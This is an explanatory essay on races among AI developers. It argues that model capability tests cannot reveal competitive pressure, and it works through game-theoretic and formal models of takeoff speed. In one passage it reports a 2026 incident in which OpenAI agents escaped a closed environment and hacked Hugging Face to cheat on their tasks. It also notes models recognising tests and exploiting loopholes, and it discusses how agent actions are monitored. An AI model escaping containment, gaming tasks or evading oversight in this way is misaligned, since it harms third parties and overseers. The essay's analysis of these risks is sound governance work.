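# Competitive races among AI developers as a risk that model testing cannot see

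## What is an AI race, and what does testing a model measure?

An AI race is a competition in which AI developers move faster, or spend less on safety, because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The competitors may be companies seeking customers and investors, or states seeking economic and military strength. Researchers were writing about such races years before ChatGPT, but the subject did not reach a wide public until September 2026. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities, which he called pacing. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers of AI more acute. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*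 (Martin), a Council on Foreign Relations interview.

These companies' standard way of looking for danger is to test the model, but a race happens between developers.

### Who competes, and for what

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the five with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, all of them American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes Grok. Epoch AI also counts as frontier developers those with fewer chips whose models can compete worldwide, such as the leading Chinese labs.

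The order at the top changes quickly. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, put Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of general capability with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's best model had 50. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, the highest score among open-weight models, which anyone can download once the developer publishes them (Kimi's had not yet done so). Three weeks later Opus 5.5 was fourth, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra in second and a Google model in third with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

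Commentators describe the prize in an AI race differently. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), AI that improves itself, talented staff, the best models, and models that merely get the best test scores. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a simpler contest for market share and investors' money.

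The two accounts fit together, since money pays for computing power, computing power goes into better models, and better models attract customers. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, writes that cash often translates "linearly" into model quality, which is probably too simple. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut in late 2026. In the third quarter it had revenue of $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion, and it takes 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, but by a shrinking margin. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion that quarter, more than twenty times what the company spent in all of 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, which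 is also a rival.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI considers growth in compute crucial to improving AI. Training compute is also useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

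### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. Testers first choose a dangerous task, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. They cannot let volunteers try to make one, so they use safer substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, a plan for growing a harmless organism, or a trial comparing novices who work with the model to novices who work without it. If these substitutes leave out the hardest part of making a real weapon, a high score may not be cause for alarm.

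Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes eliciting the model's full capabilities as the purpose of these evaluations. A model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly for reasons unrelated to its ability, so testers may use a version without the refusals. They may also add web search and software tools, reword the instructions, and let the model try repeatedly. Repeated attempts matter because a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in a hundred, and an attacker who can recognize a success needs only one. The result shows only the minimum the model can do, since a better method of elicitation may later show more.

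The testers then compare the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or a halt. The later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes thresholds as the points at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations." In the weapon example, a threshold might be that the model gives significant help to someone with only basic scientific training. Somebody has to decide which test score counts as "significant" help. A cautious developer will set a warning level below the threshold to leave room for error.

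Last, the developer decides which safeguards to use. If the model is well below the threshold, the developer can release it with its usual protections. If it is close or above, the developer may add filters that block dangerous requests, guard the model more tightly against theft, restrict who can use it, or hold it back. Developers need to repeat the tests because new tools can make an old model more capable. The policies that METR compared call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

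Testing produces a finding about one model under one set of methods. Testers do not measure why the developer wants to release it in March rather than in June.

### From a test result to an obligation

For companies, the obligation to act on an evaluation comes from a safety framework, not from the evaluation itself. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a given capability threshold. METR lists twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and smaller developers such as South Korea's Naver. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, found that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed.

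Some laws go further. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as it would for the model in the example above. The provider must evaluate such a model and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this date when discussing the tension between speed to market and thorough testing. California's SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes a company's own promises legally binding.

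The US federal government had gone no further than a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed in late September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

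### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk long had two main categories: somebody uses an AI system to do harm, or the system does harm by behaving in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories leave out a great deal and added a third, which they called structure.

Martin cites a report by Anthropic of attempted misuse, in which users in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for research that could aid in building biological weapons. The best-known recent accident is the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had given them. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to those tasks.

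A structural risk arises when a technology changes people's circumstances in a way that puts even competent, well-meaning people under pressure to make dangerous decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence, which works as long as each side can still strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate first in a crisis. Such an escalation would not require anyone to misuse an AI system or any system to malfunction, and the fighting itself might not involve AI.

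Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate accident, misuse and structural risks by asking what would happen if one party behaved differently. If the engineer were more patient, or the criminal lost access, an accident or misuse would be much less likely. A structural risk would stay about the same, because everyone else would still face the same pressure.

Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an accident. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better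 vision software would not have removed either motive. The case does not show how much of the pressure came from rivals and how much from worry about jobs inside Uber. The two are hard to separate because the unit was in danger due to its poor market prospects.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats racing as an amplifier of other risks rather than as a structural risk. It divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want) and systemic risks, and holds that competitive pressure makes all three more likely and more severe, independently of any particular capability or failure. The Uber crash fits this description well, because it was an accident that competition made more likely.

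The word "structural" has a drawback too, because it sounds as if no particular person or organization did anything wrong. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in the discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noting that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. A company that skips a safety test because a rival is ahead is still responsible for skipping it. The structural view gives a reason to doubt that replacing the company's managers would solve the problem, but it doesn't excuse them.

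### Racing and ordinary fast progress

Under race dynamics, each developer moves faster or spends less on safety because rivals might otherwise get ahead. Grey and Segerie describe how this can reinforce itself. One company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner. This improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors' positions, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but all of them invest less in safety than they would have liked.

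The word "because" matters in the definition, since AI could advance very quickly without a race. Amodei attributes the acceleration he saw from the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and a company with no competitors could use that ability too. Anthropic's computing bill is similarly ambiguous, because one would expect it from a company in a race and also from a company whose revenue is growing by about half every quarter. To show that a developer is racing, one has to show that it would have gone more slowly, or done more safety work, if its rivals had been further behind. Outsiders can rarely observe that directly. A developer can also race without being fast, as when a company two years behind the leaders drops a safety review to catch up.

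Competition can also improve safety, at least in principle. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice decided their choice, and Amodei reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a stake in this account, but he also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

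Safety frameworks and a growing number of laws set requirements for individual models, but a race consists of choices that developers make because of one another. Can requirements for individual models restrain a race, or could they make it worse? Which other measures would restrain a race: agreements between companies, national laws, a cap on training compute, or a treaty between states?

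## Why can't tests of a model reveal the pressure on its developer?

Suppose two companies have trained models with identical parameters. An outside laboratory runs the same evaluation on both models, and they get the same score, which is high enough that each company's safety framework requires a filter to block requests for help with weapons. Neither company has finished its filter. One has no close rival and would lose little by waiting another month. The other expects a rival to release a comparable model next week and fears losing customers. The second company is more likely to release its model with the filter half finished, but the laboratory cannot tell this from the scores. A longer or more sophisticated test would not help, because identical models respond to every test in the same way, apart from random variation.

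The expected harm from a release depends partly on how likely the company is to skip a safeguard. Let *s* be that chance, H₁ the expected harm without the safeguard, and H₀ the expected harm with it. The expected harm from the release is then *s* × H₁ + (1 − *s*) × H₀. In an invented example, H₁ is 100 and H₀ is 10, in arbitrary units, and *s* is 5% for a company without a close rival and 30% for a company with one. The expected harm is 14.5 for the first company and 37 for the second. Testers can help to estimate H₁ and H₀, but to estimate *s* they would have to study the company.

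### The argument, premise by premise

The thought experiment rests on four premises:

1. The result of a model test depends only on the model and on the testers' methods.
2. Competitive pressure depends on facts outside the model, such as how close the rivals are and what a delay would cost.
3. Those facts can change while the model stays the same.
4. Competitive pressure can change the chance that a developer skips safeguards.

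Premises 1 to 3 imply that a test of a model cannot reveal the pressure on its developer, and premise 4 explains why that matters. Pressure from rivals is a relation between developers, so examining one developer's model cannot reveal it, just as measuring one person cannot show whether they are the tallest in a room.

Premise 1 holds, but the race may affect how testers work. A developer testing its own model in a hurry may spend less time trying to elicit the model's full capabilities. That tends to lower the scores, so pressure can make a model look safer than it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats competition in roughly this way, as something that acts through evaluation, safety margins and the timing of releases rather than starting a disaster by itself. The temptation to hurry may also be growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes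 reliable testing before release as harder than before, because models more often recognize that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. Good tests therefore take more work, so cutting them short saves more time.

Testing all the rivals' models can show how close the rivals are. Artificial Analysis's index, for example, ranks them side by side. This is a fair objection to premise 2 for comparisons between models, but not for a test of one model. Even a full ranking covers only the models that testers can access, while a developer worries about the ones its rivals are about to release.

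Premise 3 is hard to dispute. If a rival moves its launch a month earlier, the pressure on a developer can change overnight without any change to its model.

Premise 4 is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices and their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. However, the participants were playing a game and did not face the lawsuits or public anger that a company might. The rules also made unsafe development faster, which is not true of every real shortcut. Formal models such as the one in *Prizes,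 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lead to a similar conclusion from the assumption that developers weigh the prize against the danger.

Experts have made the same connection. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected ratings and comments from 272 experts, treats competitive dynamics as a separate risk. After reading the other comments, one participant concluded that quite severe harms could be traced back to corner-cutting and pressure to deploy, and changed their scores. Another comment, however, was that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash that would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that competition need not always reduce safety. These doubts do not refute Premise 4, which requires only that pressure *can* change a developer's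 conduct, regardless of how often it has done so at real companies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the latest full edition of the closest thing the field has to a consensus document. Its chapter on risks covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on jobs and human autonomy), but has no section on competition. The report instead discusses competition in a passage on market failures, stating that it intensifies the trade-off between speed and safety and that states treat AI as a strategic asset. It thus presents competition mainly as a reason risk management may fall short. This fits the argument from levels of analysis well, although a reader who looks only at the list of risks could miss racing altogether. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it proposes no remedy.

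### Measuring, reducing and worsening a race

The thought experiment supports only the claim that tests do not measure racing. It does not show whether tests reduce racing or make it worse.

Testing a model is like inspecting a truck at the roadside. The inspector checks the brakes but doesn't learn how late the driver is running. The inspection can still keep a dangerous truck off the road, and a driver who expects one may repair the brakes beforehand, though some drivers may take a back road instead. Which of these effects is larger depends on the penalties and on how easily drivers can avoid the inspector. Whether capability thresholds restrain developers or tempt them to stop just below the threshold also depends on incentives, and this analogy can't show which will happen.

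### Traces of racing in the product

A defender of testing can reply that developers release products, and that a product includes its safeguards. Once the hurried company releases its model with an incomplete filter, the two products differ. Testers will get past that filter more often than the other company's, so a test can detect this effect of racing.

This is correct, and for some purposes it is enough. A regulator who wants to keep a badly protected model off the market doesn't need to know why its protection is bad. But the test detects the shortcut only after the company has taken it, and some shortcuts don't change the model's answers, such as skipping a week of internal review or guarding the model's parameters poorly against theft.

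It is also difficult to infer a race from a weak safeguard, since the cause might instead be inexperience, a small budget or an honest belief that the danger is slight. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered competition a major factor in AI that tells users whatever they want to hear to keep them engaged, but allowed that there were many reasons for such behavior. The cause matters because a company that lacked experience may do better with its next safeguard, whereas one that feared a rival will be under the same pressure at its next release.

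Researchers could learn more by collecting test results from many releases. If safeguards were consistently weaker when a rival's launch was near, that would be evidence of racing. The tests would supply only part of that evidence, because researchers would also need to know when each company expected its rivals to launch, and that information is in the companies' plans and messages. The sample would also be small, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

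### A threshold that stops a release

Another reply is that tests can limit the effect of competitive pressure even if they cannot detect it. If a company truly cannot release a model above a threshold until its safeguards are ready, a rival's launch next week does not affect that decision. In the earlier formula, the threshold pushes *s* toward zero regardless of the pressure.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is good evidence that a test result can change what a company does, but weaker evidence about racing, because the companies still released the models, and the report's summary does not indicate whether the extra work delayed the releases, or for how long.

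A more ambitious version would halt development itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a given milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's figures, but doubted that loss alone was a good enough basis for such a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a finished model capable, companies could game it, and limiting it would push them toward the later stages of training, which loss does not measure.

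The reply therefore shows that tests can restrain a race, but it doesn't answer the claim about measurement, because a threshold that holds back both companies in the thought experiment still doesn't reveal which of them was rushing. A threshold also does nothing about haste below it, and it restrains a company only as long as the company, or somebody with power over it, is willing to enforce it when a rival goes ahead.

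### Measuring the company instead of the model

The most promising reply, which also concedes the most to the argument, is that if pressure is part of the developer's situation, outsiders should examine the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, offers three measures: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. They appeared only days after the company's chief executive called for slower development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the values in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

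| What Anthropic measured | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | About 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| Work in which Claude at least "collaborates" | August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Work that Claude does with full autonomy | August 2026 | None of the work measured |
| Agent actions that a real-time monitor blocked | August 2026 | About 0.002% of more than 1 billion |
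| Transcripts that later monitoring flagged for a closer check | Each week | About 100,000, of which about 50 go to human reviewers |
| Safety research as a share of research and development compute | 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% |
| The same share, counting only AI-driven research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | About 12% |

To measure automation, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's model was therefore grading its own share of the work. Even if the grades are accurate, the steep rise in automation since February shows only that Claude became more useful, which is not in itself evidence of a race.

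The oversight figures bear more directly on safety. A blocking rate of 0.002% amounts to more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month, and people review only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the later monitoring flags. If the number of agents kept growing while human reviews stayed at 50 a week, that could mean that the company was putting speed ahead of care or that the automated monitors had improved and needed less help, and the published figures do not show which.

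Compute allocation seems the most direct measure of competitive pressure, since a company in a race might move chips from safety research to building the next model, but Anthropic's 6% safety share is hard to interpret. Anthropic calls it a conservative estimate because it leaves out work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety filters. The company adds that the share does not represent its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. A falling share also may not mean less compute for safety, because total compute is growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's rate at 3x. If Anthropic's research compute also quadrupled in a year while the safety share halved to 3%, safety researchers would still have twice as much compute as before.

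Data from a single week in July cannot show whether rivals influenced the safety share, but a long series might. If the share fell whenever a competitor was about to launch and recovered afterward, competitive pressure would be a likely explanation. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, which suggests that they depend partly on what other companies do. Such a shift would be evidence of competitive pressure only if it went beyond what the agreement required.

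Outsiders would also need to trust the numbers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must check that the visible compute does what the company claims and that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could help with both. Relabeling is a subtler problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the boundary between capability work and other work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they expect that companies may reframe projects to get the classification they want. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than let some capability work go uncounted.

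People inside the companies are another source of evidence. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that around the end of July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing. The letter described every company and every country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers are not a random sample of staff, and the letter does not list safeguards that anyone skipped. But it is direct testimony about the pressure, which no score on a model test could provide.

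Competition also limits what companies will let outsiders publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That explanation is a sign that Anthropic is watching its rivals, although companies in less competitive industries also guard their secrets.

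## Why would developers who value safety take more risk when they compete?

Suppose two equally strong AI companies are each developing a new model, and each can either proceed cautiously or speed up by cutting safety work. The table shows each company's score for every outcome. The scores include everything the company cares about, including its fear of causing a disaster.

| | Company B is cautious | Company B speeds up |
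|---|---|---|
| **Company A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A speeds up** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious too and 4 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 0 by being cautious and 2 by speeding up. Whatever B does, A does better by speeding up, and the same is true for B. So both speed up and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

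This can happen without either company being reckless, and both would gladly sign a binding deal to slow down together. Caring more about safety helps only if it changes the order of the scores, for instance by making a company so afraid of its own shortcuts that it no longer wants to get ahead of a cautious rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same numbers to present the case for a race between states, then rejects that case. It puts little weight on the numbers beyond their order.

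### When assurance is enough

If the score for speeding up alone falls from 4 to 2.5, each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or speeds up. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each if they hunt alone. Mutual caution is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because in either case neither company gains by switching alone.

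Which outcome the companies reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these scores, A should be cautious only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to be cautious too. If mutual racing were worth 1 instead of 2, A would need to be only 67% sure.

The dilemma can become a stag hunt if winning the race is worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would dominate the losers, who might steal its model or sabotage its data centers. They therefore lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual caution, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

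*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post, shows that greater danger can have the same effect. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss in a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever builds the AI causes one. A company that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)W − *q*D. If nobody builds, it gets zero, so building alone is worse than not building once *q* exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. But if the rival is going to build anyway, the company faces the same danger whether or not it takes part, so it might as well compete for the prize.

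According to the post, an agreement between such companies would need no penalties, only a way for each to be sure that the other was complying. This holds if both companies see the danger alike, but a single optimist is enough to bring back the race. Suppose that one chief executive puts *q* at 20% and the other at 2%, and that both consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. The optimist will build regardless of what the pessimist does, and the pessimist, knowing this, will build too. One commenter adds that executives may hope superintelligence will let them live far longer, which would make W larger for them than if they considered only profits.

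When the danger is very low and losing is less bad than winning is good, each company may prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. This situation is called deadlock. It is not a dilemma, because the companies would already have the outcome they want, even if the public disagreed. Promises of restraint from rivals would therefore not help.

### The price of one more month

In the table, a company either speeds up or doesn't. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lets developers choose how fast to go. Gan builds on earlier work on AI races, including a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the value of finishing first can weaken incentives for safety.

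Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A slower takeoff gives safety researchers more time to learn things that make every later stage less dangerous, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out all of them. Without one, each developer keeps the basic value of its business, and one also wins the prize of commercial leadership, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

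Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk month by month. A risk of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or an 11% probability of catastrophe. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. Whether a developer will accept the delay depends on four other quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward loses by arriving a month later.
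- *k* is the strength of the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^*k*, which is about 1.08 when *k* is 0.075.
- *p* is the prize's share of everything the developers together stand to gain.

Under a common rule that limits every competitor, all the developers wait together. Cumulative hazard falls by V, and everyone's reward arrives a month later, which is a loss of *r*. Nobody falls behind, so each developer's chance of winning the prize stays the same. The industry as a whole gains from the delay if V is at least *r*.

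A developer that waits alone gets a worse bargain. Only its own models become safer, and they account for one Nth of the danger, so cumulative hazard falls by just V/N. It still pays *r*. It also falls a month behind its N − 1 rivals, which costs it a fraction *k*(N − 1)/N of its chance at the prize. Since the prize makes up a share *p* of what the developer expects to receive, the loss comes to *k*(N − 1)*p*/N. The developer will therefore wait only if V/N is at least *r* + *k*(N − 1)*p*/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition:

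V ≥ N*r* + *k*(N − 1)*p*

Gan sets N at 3, *r* at 0.25% a month, *k* at 0.075 and *p* at 0.5. The coordinated industry then accepts another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires a reduction of 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 points, which is 33 times as much. If a month's delay would lower cumulative hazard by 2 points, all three developers would gain by delaying together, but none would delay alone.

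The racing developer's 8.3 points have three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.25, as it would without any rivals. Another 0.5 comes from the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that it therefore ignores. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest effect, which is what a developer gains by arriving before its rivals. This gain adds nothing for the industry as a whole, because someone wins the prize whether the takeoff is fast or slow. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* could not measure the hazard externality, because unsafe choices in its laboratory race endangered only the player who made them.

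### What the race costs in the model

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
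| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so it grows almost 3,000-fold by then. Investors might not pay for such growth if almost none of the new compute went into better models. It is easier to imagine a government adopting a rule that could add no more than a year, but that rule would lower the probability of catastrophe only to 47%.

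Unilateral restraint lowers the risk much less than the common rule does. If only one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. When a developer holds back only slightly, however, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business and speed up if it is small. Gan's chosen numbers lie exactly on the boundary between these two cases, where rivals do not react to a small change.

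A voluntary pledge by all three developers to follow the common rule would fail too, since each would gain by speeding up again. Gan also expects that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

Racing can also offset part of an improvement in safety. In Gan's model, when every developer must devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share of compute devoted to safety.

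Ideal open publication, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, is the only other policy in the model that slows developers to the pace of the common rule. All developers then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and the contest effect disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because each developer's research now moves the whole industry forward, which spreads the added danger and the time saved across all developers in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs danger against delay as a coordinated industry would.

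Publication in practice would fall short of this ideal. A developer that published after three months would have a three-month head start, and it could keep its best ideas private. Foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, would also read the findings. Gan also counts only the danger of AI systems escaping their developers' control, not the possibility that published findings would help criminals.

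### The contest effect and the hazard externality

A government trying to slow the race would want to know which of the two forces matters more, but in Gan's analysis the answer depends on which one is removed first.

If arriving early no longer improved a developer's odds of winning the prize, but each developer still ignored most of the danger it creates for others, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. That drop closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, so the contest effect seems to explain almost all of the gap.

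Suppose instead that each developer takes full account of the danger from its own research but still competes for the prize. It would then delay another month if doing so reduced the hazard by 2.75 points, rather than 8.3, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 33%. Ending the contest after that would lower the probability to 6%, which closes only 39% of the total gap. Averaged over the two possible orders of these changes, ending the contest closes 65% of the gap.

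Made separately, the two changes lower the probability by 63 and 42 points. Together that is 105 points, more than the whole gap of 69, because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives every private advantage of speed three times the weight it should, including its chance at the prize. Once it counts all of the danger, the same prize gives it much less reason to hurry. In this model, removing either force alone would eliminate more than half of the extra danger, so the 91% does not mean that only the contest is worth tackling.

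### How much rests on the inputs

The 75% probability of catastrophe is an assumption. Gan takes it, the 18-month takeoff and the three companies from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, and describes the figures as judgments. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would help if racing were 75% likely to end in catastrophe, but it cannot show that this probability is correct.

Gan also sets the strength of the contest, *k*, by assumption, without using market data. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, then picks the value of *k* that makes this their best choice. At that speed, another month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 8.3 points. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of those points, and Gan sets *k* so that the contest effect accounts for the rest. The resulting value is not absurd, since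 it gives a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Gan also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe:

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Hazard reduction a racing developer requires per month of delay | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Contest effect's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
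| Contest effect's share of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the 25% case, racing is still much more dangerous than the common rule, but on average the hazard externality now explains more of the difference than the contest effect does. Below about 12%, no value of *k* produces the 50% that Gan assumes, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are not directly comparable with Gan's figures, which assume a full-speed takeoff. Still, for someone who thinks the danger is around 5%, this model does not support the conclusion that the prize drives the race.

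The case for delay also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a perfectly coordinated industry would not do it. The common rule in the model maximizes the developers' own expected value. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting four more years for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else, so the best speed for society could be higher or lower.

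All of these numbers are less certain than the general claim that developers who share a danger and compete for a prize will go faster than they would jointly choose. That claim follows from the condition for accepting a delay if N is at least 2, *r* is positive, and faster research makes each month of delay more valuable. The last condition holds over most of the range that Gan examines.

### The number of competitors

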